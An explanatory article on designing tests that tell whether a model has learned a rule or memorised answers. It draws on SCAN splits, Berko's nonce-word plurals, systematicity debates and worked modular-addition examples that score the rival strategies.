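# How to design tests that tell a learned rule from memorised answers

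## What a memorising model and a rule-learning model do differently

Machine learning produces programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Today such a program is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples, the training set. Researchers then count how many questions the network answers correctly in a test set. The test set contains none of the training examples, so a high score suggests that the network has learned something general.

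A model may have learned less than its score suggests. A network trained on sums might answer 47 + 85 because it has learned to add, or because it has stored many sums and put the answer together from pieces of them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines generalisation as finding regularities in the training data and using them to predict unseen data, and memorisation as the rote storage of particular training examples. It places most real systems somewhere between the two. For the design of tests, a memorising model is one that answers from stored training items or fragments of them, and a rule-learning model is one that answers from the rule that generates the answers.

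Most test sets come from a random split, in which a researcher assigns each example in a collection to training or testing by chance. Both sets then have the same distribution, with the same kinds of question in about the same proportions, so the test is in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test deliberately uses a different distribution, such as sums of four-digit numbers for a model trained on sums of two-digit numbers. An in-distribution score is a good estimate of how a model will do on more of the same material, which is enough for many practical purposes, but it is a poor guide to how the model gets its answers.

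### From lookup to rule

SCAN, a benchmark of compositional generalisation (the handling of new combinations of familiar parts), uses a toy language of commands. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump right" means turn right and then jump, and "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. A model can reach an answer to "jump around right" in at least four ways.

The crudest form of memorisation is exact lookup, which returns the stored answer to a command and fails if the command isn't stored. A model can instead copy the answer to the most similar command. Given "jump around right", it finds "jump around left" and returns four left turns with four jumps, which is wrong because the turns should go right. Stitching takes more skill. A model that has seen "walk around right" and "run around right" can store their common pattern with a gap for the verb, then fill the gap with JUMP to get the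 correct answer. A model that applies the rule also gets the correct answer, but it works from smaller parts. It treats "around" as doing the turn and the action four times, whatever the direction, and "right" as the direction of the turn.

Which of these strategies succeed depends on what the training set contained.

| Strategy | "Jump around right" was in training | Only other verbs appeared with "around right" | "Around right" never appeared |
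|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | right | no answer | no answer |
| Copying the most similar item | right | wrong | wrong |
| Stitching fragments | right | right | wrong |
| Applying the rule | right | right | right |

A model that stitches together memorised fragments differs from one that uses a rule in the size of the pieces it combines. If the fragments are single words and the model has a general way of combining them, it is no different from a model that has learned the rule. To tell the two apart, a tester therefore has to know which fragments the training set contained.

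### Why a random split does not separate stitching from the rule

A random split rarely removes every command containing a given fragment from the training set. Thousands of SCAN commands contain "around right", alone or joined to other commands by "and" or "after", and a random split leaves a large share of them in training. Nearly every test item therefore falls in the middle column of the table, where a stitching model and a rule-learning model give the same answers.

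An experiment on a small sequence-to-sequence model shows how much this can hide. One part of the model read an input sequence and another part wrote an output sequence. Both parts were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward an internal state. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, every position can instead draw directly on every other position. The LSTM model had scored 99.8% on a random split of SCAN.

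Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, trained the same network design on other splits. They first kept every command with "jump around right" out of training but left in "around right" with the other verbs. The network answered 98.43% of the 1,173 test commands correctly. Then they removed "around right" with every verb, but kept "around left" and plain "right". Accuracy fell to 2.46%. Answer length cannot explain the fall, because the network had produced equally long answers almost without error when its training included "around right".

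Two further results fit the same interpretation. When the training set included "around right" with a single verb, "look", the network applied the pattern to "jump" almost perfectly. When Loula and colleagues added "around right" commands a few at a time, accuracy rose gradually, to about 70% after 64 examples and to its peak after 512. They interpreted this as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases rather than piecing together a general rule. But the network did more than combine memorised pieces. On the shorter pattern "opposite right", which it had also never seen, it averaged 47.62%, with wide variation between training runs. None of these results could be inferred from its 99.8% accuracy on the random split.

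### Berko's nonce words

Psychologists met the same problem earlier, in children. A child who says that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may know how English forms plurals, or may have heard the word "witches". In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko avoided this problem by inventing words. She showed a child a picture of a bird-like creature and said that it was a wug. She then showed two of them and asked the child to complete the sentence "There are two ...". The child had never heard "wugs", so could not have memorised it. The full test used 27 picture cards covering plurals, past tenses and possessives, with a few real words for comparison. Nineteen preschool children and 61 first-graders, aged from four to seven, took it. Twelve adults answered the same cards, and Berko used their answers as the key.

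Ninety-one per cent of the children said "wugs". The results for the ending in "glasses", a separate syllable that English adds after hissing sounds, are more instructive. While 91% of the children could say "glasses", only 36% could say "tasses", the plural of a word Berko had made up on the pattern of "glass". Most of the others said "one tass, two tass". Between preschool and first grade, the share who knew "glasses" rose from 75% to 99%, but the rise for "tasses", from 28% to 39%, was not statistically significant. The children were memorising a plural without learning the rule behind it, and a test made only of real words would have made this look like progress in grammar.

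A child can't recall the plural of a made-up word from memory, but could still get from "wug" to "wugs" by copying "bug" and "bugs". The result for "tass" counts against copying as the children's general method, because most of them did not form "tasses" even though they could have copied "glasses".

Berko recognised that a child could say "wugs" correctly without knowing the full plural rule. The plural ending sounds like "s" in "hops" and like "z" in "bids". English does not allow the "s" sound straight after "g", so a child who knows only that "wug" needs some hissing sound at the end will still choose the right one. English allows either sound after words such as "kra", "tor" and "lun", on which the children scored 79%, 85% and 86%. The difference between "wug" and "kra" was statistically significant. The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals* quotes her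 as saying, decades later, that the study "showed clearly that young children do have rules". Her figures support this for only two of the three plural endings.

### Systematicity

Thirty years after Berko, the same issue came up in an argument about neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone can learn one line of a phrase book without learning the rest, but any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and explained it by supposing that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, that is, a neural network without structured symbols, except perhaps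 at the level of the hardware that implements the symbols. No test score could settle that conclusion, and Niklasson and van Gelder's *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) remarked that it had generally been unclear whether the networks put forward in reply met the challenge at all. Test designers adopted the more modest idea that if a model handles a sentence but fails when the same words change places, it probably memorised the sentence or a large piece of it.

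The networks put forward in reply had processed sentences that were not in their training sets. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, objected that the importance of this result depended on how new those sentences were, and defined three grades of systematicity. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position that grammar allows it. It is quasi-systematic if it can also handle sentences inside other sentences ("Bob knows that Mary saw Tom"), but only when each word of the inner sentence appeared in the same position in a simple training sentence ("Jane saw Tom"). It is strongly systematic if it can correctly handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. People reach this grade easily. In Hadley's example, a child at the zoo learns the word "otter"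 when her mother points and says "this is an otter". The child soon announces that this otter is chasing the other one, using the word as the subject of a sentence for the first time.

Hadley applied the grades to a network that St. John and McClelland had built to work out who did what to whom in simple sentences. With ten nouns, ten verbs and both active and passive forms, the language had exactly 2,000 sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Hadley inferred that the split was random and pointed out that the network had therefore almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Any given noun stands in any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so training would lack that combination only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. The probability of that is less than (250/2,000)²⁰⁰, or below one in 10¹⁸⁰. The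 97% was therefore evidence of weak systematicity only, though Hadley called even that no small feat.

In 1994 Hadley examined six networks and argued that probably none was strongly systematic. Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, described a network that met that standard. They trained it on sentences in which eight of the twelve nouns appeared only as subject or only as object, and it then correctly interpreted thousands of sentences with those nouns in the other position. It succeeded partly because they had given every concept of an object ready-made connections to a slot for the doer of an action and to a slot for its target, so the network did not have to learn from examples that a noun can fill either role.

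### Capacity to memorise, and memorising

A model's size alone does not show whether it will memorise answers or learn a rule, although researchers long assumed it would give some indication. Classical machine-learning theory gives no assurance that a model flexible enough to store arbitrary data will do well on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) took standard image-recognition networks and replaced every training picture's label with a random one, so the networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Their error on new pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, was 90%, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set, but they did well on new pictures.

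The finding, now about ten years old, means that neither a network's ability to memorise its training set nor a perfect score on that set shows whether it memorised the answers or learned a rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the experiment as showing that these networks are not effectively simple models, even after allowing for how they are trained, but still generalise well on natural data. Counting a model's weights therefore cannot replace testing what it does.

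A single model can also do both. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes networks that learn the common structure of their data and also store the exceptions. They apply the common structure to any new item that is not too close to a stored one. This is called benign overfitting. Storing exceptions can even protect a rule, because a network that stores the penguin as a special case does not have to change what it has learned about other birds to accommodate it.

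Language models also mix memorised answers with learned rules, and the memorised answers can cause errors. When researchers rewrite a well-known brainteaser so that its logic becomes much simpler, models often still give the answer pattern of the original. The essay counts this as clear overfitting, but says it may do little harm on problems that don't sound like familiar ones, and cites controlled studies in which language models did learn general procedures. Asking whether a model as a whole memorises therefore makes little sense. A tester has to specify which relation is being tested, and for which items, before a score can count for or against the rule.

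## Stating the relation, the rival strategies and the criteria

To design a test, the tester first writes down the relation exactly enough for a program to produce every answer. The tester then lists the rival strategies, meaning the other ways of answering that would fit the training data, because the test will rule out only the rivals the tester thought of.

In a small arithmetic example, we can work out each rival's score by hand. Let a and b be digits from 0 to 9, and let the answer be (a + b) mod 10, the last digit of their sum. For example, 3 + 4 gives 7, and 7 + 5 gives 2. The questions form a table of ten rows and ten columns, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) also uses as an illustration. The tester picks 30 of the 100 cells at random as the test set and trains the model on the other 70.

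Besides the formula, the tester has to decide what information the model gets about the symbols. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in larger tables of this kind and gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn only from the equations that 8 comes after 7. With such symbols, relations that look different can be the same. Power and colleagues point out that, for any prime p, adding modulo p − 1 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p give the same table under different names. The ten-by-ten addition table is therefore also the table for multiplying the numbers 1 to 10 modulo 11. A model that fills it in has found the structure, but a tester can't say whether it learned addition or multiplication.

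### The criteria

A score can tell the relation from its rivals if the test meets six conditions.

| Criterion | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training includes every part that a test question needs | The model fails because it lacks a part, whatever rule it learned |
| Training leaves out the tested combination | Recall is enough to pass |
| The training data single out the intended relation | A model that learned a different, equally well-supported rule gets a low score |
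| Every rival on the tester's list scores low | A high score could come from the relation or from a rival |
| Some learner can pass after the same training | If every model fails, the fault may lie in the data |
| Length, new symbols and notation add no difficulty of their own | A model that has the rule fails for an unrelated reason |

The first two conflict, since holding out more combinations risks removing a part altogether. This is unlikely with 30 cells chosen at random, because the chance that any given row disappears completely is below one in 500,000. A tester who deliberately removed row 7 but kept column 7 would be asking the model to use 7 as the first number after seeing it only as the second. Hadley would call a model that managed this strongly systematic. Whether this test is fair depends on the encoding. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*,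 give their networks one set of inputs for the first number and a separate set for the second, so the inputs do not indicate that the 7 in one position is the same number as the 7 in the other. For such a network, "7 as the first number" is a separate part that training has to include.

### Scoring the rivals on a random split

A model that stores the 70 training cells and guesses everywhere else scores 10% on average, but a higher score does not necessarily show that a model has learned the rule.

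But addition doesn't depend on order, and a slightly better lookup can exploit that. When (a, b) is missing, the model tries the mirror cell (b, a). For a cell off the diagonal, the mirror is one of the other 99 cells, of which 70 are in training, so the model finds it with probability 70/99, or about 71%. Otherwise it guesses. The ten diagonal cells, such as 4 + 4, have no separate mirror. The expected score is

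0.9 × (70/99 + 29/99 × 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67.

A model can therefore score 67% without adding anything.

The leak is easy to overlook. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a "disjoint-pair" split meant to prevent the memorisation of pairs in addition modulo 97. The split shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs and puts 4,704 in training. It treats (a, b) and (b, a) as separate items, so the mirror of a test pair with two different numbers has exactly a 50% chance of being in training.

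It is unclear whether networks use the mirror, but closing the leak is easier than finding out. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that, under standard training, a network did not give a + b and b + a the same answer, even on its training data, until it had generalised. But Power and colleagues found that operations in which order doesn't matter tended to need less training data, and suspected that transformers can easily learn to ignore order.

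The tester closes this loophole by holding out both cells of each mirrored pair. With 15 pairs (30 cells) held out and the diagonal kept in training, the mirror-checking lookup falls back to 10%. *Non-Polynomial Wave Computation through Recurrent Resonant Scattering* (2026), on computing with scattered waves, takes the same precaution with positions (x, y) and their mirror images (x, −y). It keeps each mirrored pair on the same side of the split, both in the final test and when choosing the model's settings.

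This precaution also reduces the variety of the training data. If both orders of a pair count as one sum, the 70 training cells now contain 40 different sums, whereas a random split would give about 48. A lower test score after the change could therefore come from closing the leak or from training on fewer different sums. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports a result with the same ambiguity. When the data included only one ordering of each pair, a network's best test accuracy on addition modulo 53 was 0.85, but the network generalised again when the share of data used for training rose from 50% to 80%.

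Closing the mirror leak still leaves the floor above 10%. Power and colleagues compare filling in such a table to solving a Sudoku puzzle, which suggests another rival strategy. Every row and every column contains each digit exactly once. If a row has three blanks, a model can rule out the seven digits already there and guess among the remaining three, with a one in three chance of being right.

Checking the column as well does much better. Suppose that every row and every column has exactly three blanks, in otherwise random places. The row leaves two wrong candidates alongside the right one, and a wrong candidate survives only if the column lacks that digit too. Two of the column's other nine cells are blank, so both wrong candidates drop out with probability 7/9 × 6/8 = 21/36, one survives with probability 14/36, and both survive with probability 1/36. The expected score is

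21/36 + 14/36 × 1/2 + 1/36 × 1/3 ≈ 0.79.

The model could do even better by filling in the certain cells first and then starting again. It would be using a true fact about the table, but it would not be able to add.

Holding out more cells weakens all these strategies except plain lookup, which is at 10% anyway.

| Cells held out | Plain lookup | Lookup with the mirror cell | Elimination by row | Elimination by row and column |
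|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 67% | 33% | 79% |
| 50 | 10% | 51% | 20% | 40% |
| 70 | 10% | 35% | 14% | 20% |

The mirror scores assume a random split, and the elimination scores assume equal numbers of blanks in every row and column. With 30 cells held out, a model that scored 75% would be far above chance but still below the best rival strategy. A model therefore has to beat the best rival strategy's score, which the tester has to calculate or measure for the split in use.

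### A formal definition of a shortcut

Researchers often call a rival strategy a shortcut, but they don't agree on what the word means. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in the literature. Some researchers define a shortcut as a feature that works on data like the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. Others define it as a feature with no causal link to the answer, and a third group as a feature that small deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. According to Li and colleagues, all three definitions treat a shortcut as easy to learn and wrong. Their own definition compares features by the errors that a model makes when the features conflict. They prove that, under this definition, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has a shortcut relative to the correct feature.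 Saying that an imperfect model uses "a shortcut" therefore adds very little, and a tester needs to say which one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a definition that is more useful for designing tests. They call any function from questions to answers a predictor, and give each predictor a description length, roughly the number of bits needed to write it down in some chosen language. Let f* be the intended relation and X the set of training questions. A shortcut is a predictor r with two properties:

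- r(x) = f*(x) for every x in X;
- the description of r is shorter than the description of f*.

So r and f* give different answers to at least one question outside the training set. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same predictor and have the same length.

Their example uses strings of 0s and 1s. The relation accepts a string if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. In a training set of all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The predictor "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" makes no training errors and can be shorter than a rule for comparing the lengths of two blocks, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

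The same framework explains why an in-distribution test cannot expose a shortcut. Consider a learner that always picks the shortest predictor consistent with its training data, which theorists call a minimum description length learner. If a relation has a description of k bits and the learner sees n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

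(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 50-bit relation, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is about 0.4%. It holds whether the learner found the relation or a shortcut, because a shortcut has an even shorter description. It doesn't cover questions drawn from a different distribution than the examples.

Many rivals are not shortcuts in this sense. A list of 70 answers, each a digit from 0 to 9, takes about 233 bits to store, far more than a one-line formula for adding and dropping the tens. Real networks do store long lists, as the experiment with random labels showed, although a learner that always preferred the shortest description would never choose one. The tester therefore has to include long memorised tables among the rivals, as well as rules that are too simple.

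### Where the rule and the rival disagree

A test can distinguish a rival strategy from the relation only on questions where the two give different answers. Making the rival less reliable in the test than in training is not always enough to expose it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses questions with two possible answers and two cues. One cue is equally reliable in every dataset, while the reliability of the other, the shortcut, varies. In one of Li's examples, the stable cue is right 77.5% of the time, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. With enough data, the learner follows the shortcut. In one test set, the shortcut is right 85% of the time, so a model that follows it still beats one that follows the stable cue, even though the test distribution differs from the training distribution. In another,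 the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, so the same model does worse than chance.

A designer can go further and build the test so that the rival strategy gives one particular wrong answer to each question. Yang and colleagues did this with transformers that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, again modulo 10. One model read the full written working of a calculation. In training, the final answer always matched a value from deep inside that working, so the model could copy the value without calculating anything. The test questions had the same format, but the match no longer held. Accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the answers were the copied value. This pattern of errors identifies the strategy behind the failure, which ordinary wrong answers would not do. A second model, which read only the current subproblem and could not see the value, scored 87.3%, so the questions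 were still answerable.

Yang and colleagues built six such tests, and in at least one, the rival strategy did not explain all the answers. The cue in that test was a weighted total of several values in the working. Accuracy fell to 14.7%, and 69.7% of the answers matched the cue. About one answer in six matched neither the relation nor the listed rival.

### When the training data fit another rule

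Suppose the tester wants a harder test than a random split and holds out every cell where a + b is 10 or more. That leaves 55 training cells and 45 test cells. Each digit still appears in training as a first number, as a second number and as an answer. Mirror cells always fall on the same side of the split, so checking mirrors does not help the mirror-checking lookup.

In all 55 training cells, the last digit of a + b is a + b itself, so plain addition fits the training data perfectly. It gets all 45 test cells wrong, which is worse than guessing. For 7 + 5, for example, it answers 12 where the key has 2. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, plain addition is a shortcut because it is shorter than "add, then drop the tens" and agrees with it throughout training. It is also what a sensible learner would conclude, since no training example involves dropping the tens. Whether a rule counts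 as a shortcut depends on the relation the tester chose, and the definition does not require that choice to be reasonable.

On this split, a model that does ordinary addition gets all 45 blank cells wrong, while a model that knows only that no digit repeats in a row or column fills them all in correctly by elimination. Row 1 has a single blank, at 1 + 9, and lacks only the digit 0. Row 2 lacks 0 and 1, and since column 9 now contains a 0, the answer to 2 + 9 must be 1 and the answer to 2 + 8 must be 0. The remaining rows can be filled in the same way, one by one.

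The remedy is to include training examples that rule out the alternatives. Adding 5 + 5 = 0 to the training set excludes both plain addition and addition capped at 9. It doesn't exclude a rule that gives 0 for every sum of 10 or more, but adding 5 + 6 = 1 does. A random split with 70 training cells includes on average about 31 whose sums are 10 or more, so the problem hardly arises there. It is most likely in splits that remove a whole region of the table, which designers like because they look demanding.

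No finite training set excludes every alternative to the intended rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example with three sums modulo 5, where a lookup table and the rule both fit the training cells but only the rule carries over to the rest of the table. Even with 99 of the 100 cells in an addition table for the digits 0 to 9, the rule "the last digit of a + b, except that 7 + 5 gives 4" fits as well as the real one if 7 + 5 is the cell left out. The data can therefore single out the intended relation only given some prior idea of which rules deserve consideration.

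### Which rule counts as right

One answer is to take the rule that people would infer. Berko did this by using adults' responses as her answer key. English plurals seem to allow no other standard, since the plural of "wug" is whatever English speakers say it is.

The objection is that people draw on far more than the training examples. Almost anyone shown the 55 cells would say that 7 + 5 is 12, because they learned to add at school. A network given arbitrary symbols lacks that knowledge, and a person given the same symbols might see no pattern. Marking a model against human answers therefore tests both whether it learned from the examples and whether it shares people's background knowledge.

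The other answer is to take the simplest rule that fits the training data. This needs no human subjects and works for relations about which people have no intuitions. But how simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. In ordinary notation, dropping the tens is an extra step after adding. On a mechanical counter with one wheel, 0 follows 9 automatically, and plain addition needs a second wheel. The choice of language therefore determines which rule the 55 cells support. The simplest rule can also be one that nobody would defend. In the example with blocks of 0s and 1s, a list of two strings may be the simplest predictor that fits, and a tester who used it as the answer key would have to mark 000111 wrong.

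Neither answer works as a general definition, but a tester rarely needs one. The tester can usually add training examples until both answers give the same rule. If the training strings run to 40 symbols, the list of accepted strings grows to 20 entries while the general rule stays the same length, so the rule will be simpler by any ordinary measure. With 70 random cells of the addition table, people who know the digits and a program that searches for short formulas should both arrive at (a + b) mod 10. When the two answers disagree and the tester can't add examples, a low score shows only that the model didn't learn the tester's rule.

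### Whether a learner could pass

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) give testers a way to check whether a training set provides sufficient evidence for a relation. They treat the relation as a tree of small functions, each of which takes the results of the functions below it. A very simple learner, which already knows the shape of the tree, memorises each function's output for each input seen in training. A split is fair if this learner learns the whole relation, which happens when the training set includes every possible input to every function at least once.

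Their smallest example has eight sentences of logic, each of the form "X implies Y" or "X implies not Y", where X and Y are either true or false. Four go into training:

- true implies false;
- true implies not false;
- false implies not true;
- false implies true.

These four sentences cover both inputs to "not". They also cover all four input combinations for "implies", because "not false" is true and "not true" is false. A learner that works in steps therefore has everything it needs for the four held-out sentences, such as "true implies not true", although it never saw them. Four sentences are enough because "implies" receives only truth values, whatever phrases produced them.

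Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger test, in which a model had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The three answers were equally common. After 500,000 training examples, four standard models scored between 47% and 54% on the test, although one of them, an LSTM, had reached 98% on its training set. Two networks built to follow the tree scored 80% and 90%. Missing evidence cannot explain the failures, since the simple learner solved the task perfectly. By the same standard, Geiger and colleagues judged some earlier tests unfair because those tests held out every example of a function acting on a particular input. Too much evidence also spoils a test. When they added training examples beyond the minimum, the task gradually became one of memorisation.

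Their guarantee holds for a learner that starts with the right tree and sees the result of every step. This standard is too strict for the addition table, because if addition is a single function of two digits, the simple learner has to see all 100 pairs, leaving none to hold out. The tester needs a learner that makes stronger assumptions, such as a program that tries formulas from shortest to longest and stops at the first that fits. A formula unrelated to addition would have a chance of about 10⁻⁷⁰ of matching 70 cells.

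Such a learner helps in interpreting failures. Power and colleagues found that their networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table in training. But the data were sufficient, because a polynomial of that degree in two variables has only ten coefficients, and a program can solve for them from a small part of the table. The failure therefore came from the networks and the way they were trained. The same reasoning applies to a full benchmark, though running the rivals and a capable learner on one takes more work.

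### Difficulty that has nothing to do with the relation

A model that has learned the rule can still fail if the test questions differ from the training questions in some other way. Suppose the tester holds out the ten cells whose answer is 0. The model sees 0 many times as an input but never as an answer, so it learns never to output 0. It may fail on 3 + 7 for that reason alone. Position in the text can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* treats the position where a sum begins as a separate variable and shifts it by adding filler text before the sum, which leaves the numbers unchanged.

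Length is harder to judge, because it is sometimes part of the relation. A rule about equal blocks of 0s and 1s should hold for blocks of any length, so longer strings are a proper test of it. In other cases, length increases only as a side effect of testing new combinations. Yang and colleagues also tested their models on calculations with longer working than any in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the model that read the full working scored 24.5%, while the model that read one subproblem at a time scored 99.3%. They noted that such errors do not by themselves identify what the model had learned, and built the tests with the copied value to identify it.

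A tester can check for irrelevant difficulty by changing the format without changing the question. Suppose training contained 3 + 4, and the test places its sums after a paragraph of text. The tester can put 3 + 4 after the same paragraph. If the model now gets 3 + 4 wrong, it has trouble with the format, and its errors on the held-out sums are no evidence that it lacks the rule.

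## Holding out a word: the SCAN benchmark

SCAN applies the design of the addition table to a small language. A program produces every correct answer, and a tester can hold out uses of a word instead of cells of a table. Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They simplified an older set of navigation tasks so that each command had exactly one correct sequence of actions.

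The commands use 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", and "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". A few rules map the commands to answers, which use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
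| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| x twice, x thrice | the actions of x, two or three times |
| x and y | the actions of x, then those of y |
| x after y | the actions of y, then those of x |

"Turn" adds nothing besides the turning, so "turn around left" means four left turns.

The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates in three steps:

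1. "Jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
2. "Walk thrice" gives WALK WALK WALK.
3. "And" keeps the order, so the answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

In "run right twice after turn around left", the order changes:

1. "Run right" gives RTURN RUN, and "twice" makes it RTURN RUN RTURN RUN.
2. "Turn around left" gives LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN.

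The grammar has five verbs, two directions and three manners (plain, "opposite" and "around"), which make 30 phrases. Four of the verbs can also be used without a direction, bringing the total to 34. Each phrase can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 simple commands. A full command is either one simple command or two joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. Answers are scored by exact match, so an answer counts as right only if every action in it is right.

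### The original splits and their results

Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 network designs five times on every split. All were recurrent networks, such as LSTMs and the simpler gated recurrent units (GRUs). Half the designs had attention, a mechanism that gives the network access to every input word while it produces the answer.

| Split | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best design's accuracy |
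|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80%, chosen by chance | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | answers of up to 22 actions | answers of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" only by itself | "turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" only by itself | "jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with little training data. An LSTM scored about 93% when trained on 4% of the commands, 54% with 2% and 5% with 1%. But even the 2% training set, about 420 commands, contained every simple command in the test, eight times each on average, so joining two familiar pieces was enough to answer correctly. Researchers still use this version of SCAN. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of commands in training from 4% to 80% to study which combinations small models get wrong.

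The length split tests more than length, because it also removes some combinations of words from training. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, which is too long for any training command to contain it. The same is true with "right" in place of "left", and with "look", "run" or "jump" in place of "walk". Of the 3,920 test commands, 3,144 contain one of these missing phrases, and the other 776 join two simple commands that both appear in training. A model that could join familiar pieces but not work out the missing ones would score about 20%, close to the best published result.

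The match may be a coincidence, because a further experiment points to another difficulty. When Lake and Baroni stopped the networks from ending their answers before the correct length, the accuracy of the best design on this split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. The 776 commands alone cannot account for that, so the network must have been able to produce many of the missing phrases, and some of its errors came from ending answers too early. The design that did best across all the splits rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

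### Why "turn left" passed and "jump" failed

The last two splits in the table are built the same way. In each, the held-out command appears in training only by itself, repeated until it makes up about 10% of all training examples, and the test contains every longer command that uses it. Yet the score is 90.3% on one split and 1.2% on the other.

Lake and Baroni attributed the gap to how the two actions appear in the training answers. LTURN is part of the answer to "walk left", "jump around left" and many other commands. By a count from the grammar, it occurs in the answers to about two thirds of the distinct training commands in the "turn left" split. In the "jump" split, JUMP occurs in the answer to only one of the 13,204 distinct training commands, "jump" itself. A network trained on the first split therefore gets plenty of practice in placing LTURN among other actions, while a network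 trained on the second never has to place JUMP next to another action.

The two splits also differ in their inputs, which leaves room for another explanation. "Turn" and "left" both occur in other training commands, such as "turn opposite left" and "walk left", whereas "jump" never occurs in a longer training command. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations by keeping the "jump" split but changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout. With this familiar action, a transformer scored almost perfectly, even though the word was still new to longer commands.

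The network also made some odd errors despite its high score on "turn left". Lake and Baroni examined a typical run and found 45 errors, all in commands where one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

In the "jump" test, Lake and Baroni measured the similarity between the network's internal representations of whole commands, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The training command most similar to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the one most similar to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned to treat "jump" as a verb like the others, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

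To test whether a few examples would be enough to show the network that "jump" is an ordinary verb, Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested the network on the rest. It scored 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a rule for all verbs should go from failing almost everything to passing almost everything as soon as it recognises "jump" as a verb. Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise as a sign that the networks generalise well but do not follow all-or-nothing rules.

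That reading needs some caution, because each figure is an average over five runs, and an average can rise smoothly even if each run improves abruptly at a different point. The speed of the rise also depends on how the network is trained. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) got 58.2% from a GRU with attention after adding a single longer "jump" command, and 99.6% after adding 32. But their scores also rose gradually, reaching 67.8%, 80.3% and 88.0% with two, four and eight commands.

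### A new word or a new combination

Much of the early criticism of SCAN came from its creators, Lake and Baroni. In Loula's study, which they co-authored, they argued that the "jump" split tests learning a new word quickly more than it tests combining words. A stitching model could pass it by putting JUMP into the patterns it had stored from other verbs.

Loula and colleagues therefore held out combinations, such as "around right", whose individual words were all common in training. One of their splits instead held out shorter phrases in which "right" directly follows a verb, such as "run right", but kept "run left", "run opposite right" and "run around right". Accuracy was 23.49%. The network had learned the longer uses of "right" but could not work out the simplest one from them.

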